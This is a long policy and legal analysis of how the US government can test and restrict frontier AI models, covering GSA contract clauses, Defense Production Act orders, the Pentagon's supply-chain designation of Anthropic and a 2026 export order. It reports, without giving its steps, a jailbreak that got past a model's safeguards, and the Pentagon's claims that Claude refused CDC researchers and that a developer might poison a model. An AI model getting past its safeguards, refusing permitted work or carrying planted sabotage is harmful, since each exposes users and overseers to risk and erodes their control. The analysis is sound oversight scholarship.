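| New models | Reasonable effort to give 30 days' access to a major new version before it replaces the old one, and 15 days for a minor one | 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model; best efforts to give access to the successor if an outside provider retires the old one |
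| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives the notice periods for new models in the final clause. They protect the government as a customer but don't delay a public launch. A developer can release a model the same day it tells GSA that it wants to add the model to its contract in 30 days.

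The right to test for "safety" and other factors is broad enough to cover tests for hacking or biological weapons risks. But the government would normally be testing the product it had bought, with the usual refusals in place, so it would learn less than CAISI does from testing versions without those refusals. The March draft might have reduced this problem because it barred an AI system from refusing a request based on its maker's "discretionary policies", though it did not require anyone to retrain a model. It also gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. The June draft narrowed that licence to the work described in the contract and stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

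GSA also narrowed which products the clause covers. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when the LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Where the clause applies, it still overrides the seller's commercial terms, so a developer can't rely on standard terms of service that forbid customers to benchmark its model.

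Many agencies buy AI from an intermediary that builds a product on someone else's model. The intermediary must comply with the clause even if it doesn't control the model, but it only has to pass its duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. FedScoop reports that Nvidia had lobbied for this limit, arguing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". If the intermediary runs a copy of the model in its own data centre, the developer may never handle government data and so may have no duties under the clause. The intermediary could then have difficulty getting answers from the developer, as the maker of the hospital sepsis tool would from its supplier.

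Vendors and civil-liberties groups had objected most to the drafts' rules on ideology. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause removes the list of "unbiased AI principles" but still lets officials ask for documentation and testing methods connected with them. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Contractors will have the same trouble, and an official who dislikes a company could exploit the unclear wording. Still, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political abuse than the drafts had.

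GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its published buying rules that applies to a whole category of contracts. Its staff must follow the text of such deviations, according to a July memo from GSA (2026). GSA has promised formal rulemaking later. Federal procurement law generally requires agencies to publish a significant purchasing policy for comment before it takes effect, so a contractor could object that the final wording never went through that process. GSA would answer that it published a draft in June and warned in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that a deviation might follow. Most of the later changes also favoured contractors, so few of them have a reason to sue.

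### Defence Department contracts

The Pentagon has long tested what it buys. Its traditional supply contracts let officials test goods during manufacture, and Congress requires realistic operational tests before most major weapons go into full production. Similar contract terms for a frontier model would let officials examine it during training.

But the Pentagon has bought frontier AI under looser arrangements. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, and the next month it announced agreements of the same maximum size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction", a type of agreement that Congress exempted from most procurement rules so that the Pentagon could attract technology companies. The standard inspection terms don't automatically apply to such agreements. The two sides negotiate their own terms and usually don't publish them,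 so outsiders can't tell how much testing OpenAI accepted.

The department's published policy has since focused more on speed and freedom of use. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days. He also wanted new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing.

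### The Procurement Act

Presidents usually base government-wide contract terms on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 (the Procurement Act). It lets the president set purchasing policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" system. Courts have traditionally required only a "reasonably close nexus" between the policy and that goal. In 1979, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington allowed President Carter to deny large contracts to companies that exceeded his voluntary limits on wages and prices. The limits covered a company's pay and prices in general, but the court accepted that they could lower the government's costs.

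*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* calls this a lenient standard and concludes that courts would probably uphold an order putting safety conditions in all federal AI contracts. Litigation over a COVID-19 vaccination requirement makes that prediction less certain for the more ambitious conditions. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require vaccination of most people working for federal contractors, reasoning that healthier workers would miss fewer days and finish government work more cheaply. Federal appeals courts in Cincinnati, New Orleans and Atlanta held that he had probably exceeded his authority.

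The Cincinnati court reasoned that the Act lets a president make the government a more efficient buyer, but not make contractors' own operations more efficient. The New Orleans court warned that Biden's theory would also let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight. A fourth court, in San Francisco, upheld the vaccine mandate, but vacated its decision as moot after Biden ended the policy in 2023. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The New Orleans court, despite having rejected the vaccine mandate, still gave presidents considerable room in 2025 when it upheld a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers.

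Grant conditions have a weaker legal basis. The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, so a president generally needs a statute to add new conditions to grants. In 2018 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that President Trump needed authority from Congress to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limited their cooperation with immigration officers. Agencies still have some discretion. Under Executive Order 14110, recipients of federal research money were to follow a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. A similar rule could make university laboratories test the models they build, but it would affect frontier developers less because their money comes mainly from investors and customers.

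### Conditions outside the funded work

A contract condition can also violate the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, Congress's requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. Because the decision protects speech, a developer could not use it to challenge a condition that goes beyond the funded work without showing that the condition burdened a constitutional right.

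Suppose a developer sells the tax authority a help-desk assistant built on model A, offers the public a more powerful model B, and is still training model C.

A clause that lets officials test model A has a strong legal basis. The tax authority needs to know whether its assistant gives correct answers and whether it leaks taxpayers' records, so the tests are clearly connected to efficient purchasing. Officials don't need a warrant because the developer has agreed to the tests. GSA's clause is of this kind.

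A clause requiring tests of all three models is harder to defend. The government could argue that B or C may soon replace A, and that a flaw in the developer's training methods could affect every model it makes. The 1979 decision also supports the government's case, since Carter's limits covered work unrelated to the government. The developer would cite the vaccine rulings and say that the tax authority gains nothing from tests of a model it will never buy. A narrower clause, covering only models that share A's training or are due to replace it, would answer much of this objection. Congress could remove the doubt, as it did for Chinese telecommunications equipment in 2018, when it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment made by Huawei, even in work unrelated to the government.

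A clause forbidding the developer to release model C anywhere before the government had tested it would be the most vulnerable. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggested in 2024 that federal purchasing rules could include a term like this, which would act as a licensing system for companies that take government money. But an early release of C would not make the help desk slower or more expensive, so the government would have to argue that criminals might use C to attack the tax authority's computers. That argument is at least as indirect as Biden's about sick days. A judge might also ask, under the major questions doctrine, whether Congress meant a law on efficient purchasing to control the release of new technology. If the developer planned to publish C's weights or research about it, the developer could also cite the 2013 decision. If the developer broke its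 promise, the tax authority could end the contract, but the model would already be public.

### What a developer loses by walking away

Crowell & Moring described M-26-04 as the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, partly because the government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services. It is a much smaller customer for frontier developers. When OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement in June 2025, it had just reported annualised revenue of about $10 billion:

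$200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2 per cent

This comparison overstates the government's importance as a customer, because $200 million was a maximum. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million at the start, or 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, and OpenAI's sales have grown severalfold since then. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a year of access for $1. Such low prices show that the companies were eager for government users, but also that they would lose little immediate income by leaving.

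The penalties in GSA's clause are also modest. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing its system only up to 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. That limit would be $1 million on a $4 million order and 25 cents on a one-dollar licence.

Government work can also reassure banks and hospitals that a product is secure, and it gives a company contact with the officials who write AI policy. These benefits may persuade a developer to accept tests of the product it sells to the government, but they are less likely to persuade it to delay a launch that could bring in billions of dollars. A developer can build a separate government product, as Anthropic did in 2025 with its Claude Gov models for national-security agencies. Officials who test such a product learn less about the models that everyone else uses.

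Google and Microsoft have more government business to lose than a company that mainly sells AI. Together with Amazon and Oracle, they share a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and they sell software across the government. Overly demanding terms could still drive other suppliers away. Palantir, a large defence software company, asked GSA to withdraw its draft clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the final version could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government.

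The government could put more pressure on developers through their business partners. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* proposes barring contractors from doing business with companies that don't meet the government's safety conditions. A developer that refused testing might then lose its cloud provider and many corporate customers as well as its federal sales. The paper describes this as a novel and aggressive use of contract conditions, but one that would probably survive in court. The vaccine rulings make that doubtful unless Congress passes a statute like the one on Huawei. The Pentagon tried similar pressure in 2026, when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute.

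## The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, from February 2026

The contract dispute behind Anthropic's designation was about how the Pentagon could use the company's models, not about testing them. It matters here because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make a company accept its orders. President Biden's reporting demand had used only the Act's power to collect information. If the government can use Title I to make a developer supply a model on terms it has rejected, it might also be able to make one supply a model for testing.

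### The dispute over lawful use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for its Pentagon work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

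The Pentagon did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. Few commanders would want to depend on that. Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

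On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

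The Pentagon never carried out the threat to use the Act. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act would treat Anthropic's technology as essential to national defence, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

### Rated orders

The government most often uses Title I to get its orders filled first. An agency places a rated order, which the company must put ahead of its other work. If Anthropic had too few chips to serve everyone, a rated order for Claude would get the Pentagon's queries answered before a bank's. The highest rating, DX, goes to the most urgent programmes and outranks the ordinary rating, DO. The company must also pass the rating on to suppliers it needs for the work, such as its cloud provider, and can't charge the government more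 than it charges for comparable commercial orders.

Title I also lets the president make a capable company accept a contract it doesn't want, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has seldom used it since, though it redirected medical supplies under Title I during the COVID-19 pandemic.

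Commerce Department regulations allow a company to reject a rated order on a few grounds, including that:

- the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment
- the company doesn't supply the item or perform the service
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

Commerce can override these grounds. The company must also reject an order it can't fill by the delivery date, but must then offer the earliest date it can meet.

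Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Rozenshtein expects that the criminal penalties would lead a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

In return, section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages and penalties for anything it does to comply, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A bank whose service slowed because of a rated order could not collect damages from the developer. But section 707 does not require the government to cover the company's costs. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse makers of the herbicide Agent Orange for what they had paid to settle claims by Vietnam veterans. A developer forced to supply a dangerous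 version of its model would have a defence if victims sued, but might have to pay its own legal bills.

### An existing product or a new one

Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal position depends on whether it is ordering an existing product on new terms or a different product. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions is the same model with the same weights. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. It could also invoke its right to insist on its regular terms of sale. Rozenshtein considers the question close but thinks the president's broad power to set conditions on allocations slightly favours the government.

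An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain military tasks would look much more like an order for a new product. The government would point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security also hold that the government can use Title I to make companies accept orders for products they don't ordinarily make. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly. The major questions doctrine supports Baker's reading.

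The government would have a stronger case here than the FBI had in its fight with Apple over a locked iPhone, because Title I of the Defense Production Act, unlike the All Writs Act, expressly lets the president compel companies to supply things.

### Using a rated order to test a model

Nobody has yet used a rated order to test a frontier model, so any answer must rest on the same distinction. Suppose the Pentagon wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into military networks, and it sends the developer a rated order for two weeks of queries, starting a month before the model's planned release.

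The Pentagon would argue that the developer already sells queries to its models, and that this order only moves up the delivery date. The developer would answer that the new model isn't on sale, and the regulation appears to let it refuse if only its own staff use the model. That answer is weaker once the developer gives selected outsiders early access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it offered Mythos to partners for defensive cybersecurity. The developer could hardly claim not to supply a model that other companies were already using, though it might distinguish a free trial from a sale.

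The Pentagon would have more trouble ordering the developer to run the tests itself, because developers test models for their own purposes and generally don't sell testing as a service. A company that does sell evaluations would find it harder to refuse a rated order, but it couldn't do the work without access to the model.

The Pentagon's case for demanding a version with reduced safeguards depends on how the developer would have to reduce them. Some safeguards are separate filters that the developer can switch off. Claude Gov, the version for national-security agencies, already lacked the commercial version's ability to intervene when someone made a harmful request. Developers also often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so the Pentagon could argue that it was ordering something that already existed. The developer would reply that it lends these versions to a few evaluators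 under voluntary agreements and doesn't sell them. It might also stop making them for CAISI if that exposed it to compulsory orders. If no such version existed and the developer had to retrain the model, the Pentagon would be ordering a new product.

The Pentagon's best argument for access to model weights is that developers already install copies of their models outside their own servers. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and could not alter the model or shut it down afterwards. An order to install a similar copy of the next model on an approved server would arguably be an order for an existing product. The Act's definition of materials also includes technical information that accompanies a product.

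The developer could accept that argument and still refuse to let officials study or retrain the weights, since its customers pay only to run the model. It could add that Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953, so the president shouldn't be able to obtain the same property with a purchase order. A court might uphold an order for a sealed copy that evaluators could only query, but it would be much less likely to uphold an order for unrestricted weights.

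Title I is also a poor basis for a release hold, even if the government argues that a condition on its order could bar the developer from serving anyone else until the tests were finished. Under the Act, the president can use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal distribution. The chips that run a model are scarce, but the model itself isn't, because its developer can copy it as often as it likes.

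The government would also need to act before Title I expires with most of the Act, although the protection in section 707 is permanent.

### Two supply-chain laws

The Pentagon did carry out its other threat on 3 March 2026, when Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The statutes differ mainly in whose conduct they cover.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
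|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the official must find | Less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | Less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available |
| Safeguards | A consultation within the department and an explanation to Congress | Notice and a chance for the company to respond, which the agency can delay in urgent cases |
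| Where Anthropic sued | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Congress passed section 3252 because it worried that hostile suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The section lets the secretary exclude a company from contracts for computer systems used in intelligence, military command or weapons. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers subcontractors. Neither law provides for testing a model. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, arguing among other things that the government was punishing its speech and had given it no chance to respond.

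### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She held that an adversary under section 3252 is someone who might secretly sabotage a system, and that Anthropic had openly argued over contract terms. The Pentagon had first claimed that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. When the evidence showed that this was impossible, it argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

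The Pentagon's own tests undermined that argument. Each time Anthropic supplied a new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluated it before anyone used it in operations. Anthropic did not supervise the tests and couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Lin found that officials had not explained why these tests would fail to detect sabotage, or why the Pentagon couldn't simply stop buying Claude.

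She also found procedural failures. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memorandum was dated three days after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

On the First Amendment, Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael, in his memorandum, had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin also held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin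 rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. On 8 April it had already refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of wartime purchasing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

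The majority accepted that Anthropic had not acted with malice but held that section 4713 doesn't require malice. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the way Anthropic trained Claude could be a risk even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, because the training might limit what the military could do. The judges also decided that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before the designation hadn't affected the outcome. They found that the Pentagon designated Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

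Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had allegedly objected to a military operation. Lin had considered the same incidents and found them weak evidence. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation. The courts therefore disagreed about the evidence as well as the law, although the majority did not reject Lin's reading of section 3252. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 also required malicious intent.

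On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had extended a law about hostile foreign suppliers to every government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report based partly on Reuters. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, no decision was publicly known.

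Lin's permanent injunction remained in place after the Washington ruling, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. The government had appealed her preliminary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under section 4713, but can't enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's wider boycott.

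### Exclusion as pressure to accept testing

Suppose the Pentagon demands access to a developer's unreleased models and designates the company a supply chain risk when it refuses. If the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon would have a fairly good case for excluding models it might otherwise buy. It could argue that an untested model might fail or refuse orders during an operation, and it wouldn't have to show that the developer meant any harm. Its case would be weaker if it had no plans to use the model, because a product outside the supply chain is unlikely to endanger it.

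Officials' reasons would also matter, because the Washington judges accepted a designation over a refused contract term, while Lin rejected one she considered punishment for speech. A developer that publicly criticised compulsory testing would have a much stronger case if officials attacked it for that criticism before assessing any risk. Under Lin's reasoning, officials would also have to give an American company notice and a chance to reply, except in a real emergency.

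The wider boycott would have given the Pentagon far more leverage over Anthropic than canceling the Pentagon's own contracts. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. But Hegseth had no statutory authority for the boycott, so a developer that refuses testing should be able to keep its cloud provider and its commercial customers. Even with the section 4713 designation in force, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November stock-market listing, according to Adevărul.

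The Washington ruling may also make developers less willing to share what they know. Seventeen former national-security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that companies could not promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Reporting test results carries a similar risk, because if a model sometimes refuses instructions or behaves unpredictably, the Pentagon could use those results as evidence for excluding its developer.

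The government can also lose access it already has when it excludes a supplier. The Pentagon could evaluate each new version of Claude because Anthropic supplied it for military use. If the Pentagon stops buying Claude, it loses its contractual opportunity to test the next version.

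## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it couldn't stop others from using it. The Commerce Department came much closer to doing so in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs an export licence. Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Commerce didn't ask for any tests in the letter, but by the time it withdrew the letter 18 days later, government evaluators had retested Anthropic's safeguards and the company was about to promise officials earlier access to future models.

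### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

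The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only after that failed, according to an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

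Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. In practice, the order about foreigners took both models off the American market, although export law gives Commerce no direct power over domestic sales.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The permission also covered the institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

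| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American institutions, as Anthropic restored their access |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved American institutions, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government |

### Two accounts of the security flaw

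Anthropic says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Most of the government's account comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Semafor reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. That concern would fit export law better than the jailbreak does, because it is about who receives the technology.

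Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw. On 30 June Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement hadn't mentioned. It said every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including some of its own older and weaker ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

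Anthropic's comparison is fairly specific, but the company ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The government gave less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, officials must have either thought the model too dangerous even with strong safeguards or relied on evidence they have not published.

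### The legal powers in the letter

One of the two powers Lutnick cited was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress's example of such a control was a letter telling a company that it needs a licence. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power before.

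The other was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS often sends such letters about semiconductors, but they usually concern particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

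The letter covered every foreign person. That included, for example, a Canadian accountant in Toronto who uses Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet, even though she doesn't work for an intelligence service and Canada isn't one of the listed countries. Harvard Law Review found the choice of regulation odd for this reason, and noted that the letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown was more sympathetic to the government. It thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person.

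The government could reply that a spy can easily open an account in Toronto, so a ban limited to the listed countries would achieve little. This is a reasonable argument for checking customers' identities but a weaker one for cutting off all customers, especially if Anthropic could have developed the checks within a few weeks.

Section 4817 contains no similar list of countries, so it might better support a worldwide control. But it covers technologies the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Commerce hadn't announced any such process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and the models had been out for only three days.

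### Whether a query is an export

Commerce also needed an export to control. A foreign user abroad who queries the model receives an answer from a server, but not the weights or source code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". If the user were in the United States, Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

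BIS's past statements favour Anthropic. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. Mayer Brown says that companies widely rely on these to conclude that such use isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on BIS's website in late June 2026. Phillips-Robins (2026) concluded in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* that there was no "export" for the letter to restrict.

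The government's most practical reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that if a customer can reproduce much of a model by querying it, selling queries amounts to transferring the technology gradually.

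Harvard Law Review responds to the distillation argument by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a query a release. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary user, such as an accountant working on a spreadsheet, will ever make. It might justify a limit on bulk use, but hardly a ban on ordinary use.

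Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign customer instructions for building such software, that answer could be an export even though the model stayed where it was. This theory avoids the problem with "release" because the customer clearly receives the answer.

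The theory would work well against a company that knowingly sold such answers. It fits the June letter less well because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and, as Mayer Brown notes, didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone make. Most answers, including the accountant's, have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so Commerce would have to argue that it can block all of them because a few might be dangerous. Rozenshtein thinks that argument depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. If they reliably stop the dangerous answers, a total ban is hard to justify. On this theory, tests of the safeguards would help decide whether the order was lawful.

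Anthropic might also have claimed that Fable 5 fell under the exemption for published material because it was already widely available. Harvard Law Review considers this plausible, but Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without letting anyone copy it. The company would also have had trouble combining this claim with its better argument, that users never receive the model at all.

Sanctions law covers services more clearly than export law does. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review considers the Act an even weaker basis for the order than export law.

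### Weights and the Remote Access Security Act

Commerce would have had a much stronger case if it had controlled only the weights. The weights are the technology itself, and copying them to a computer abroad exports them. An Anthropic engineer from India who can open the files in San Francisco has received them in a way the accountant never does. Mayer Brown says the letter was the first in which Commerce treated a whole model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

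A control on the weights would have been legally easier, but it would have done little about a jailbreak that worked through ordinary queries. Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls or rents, so the control would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem, and that over time it would make it harder for American developers to hire abroad.

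Congress may close this gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the letter cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the agency already has. The government could answer that Congress sometimes passes a law to settle a doubt, and that a bill only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what the 2018 Act means.

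If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer have to show that a query releases technology. It would still have to classify the model as a controlled item or find a prohibited use, and the military-intelligence regulation would still not fit the case of the Canadian accountant. The bill would affect testing mainly indirectly, because a developer that needed a licence to serve its foreign customers would have a strong reason to accept tests as a condition of the licence. At present, the developer can argue that it doesn't need a licence to serve them.

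### How the order led to tests

The letter included instructions for applying for a licence through BIS's online portal, but the published accounts describe talks rather than a licence application. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and Semafor described the discussions that followed as intense and daily.

During these talks Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, particularly during routine coding.

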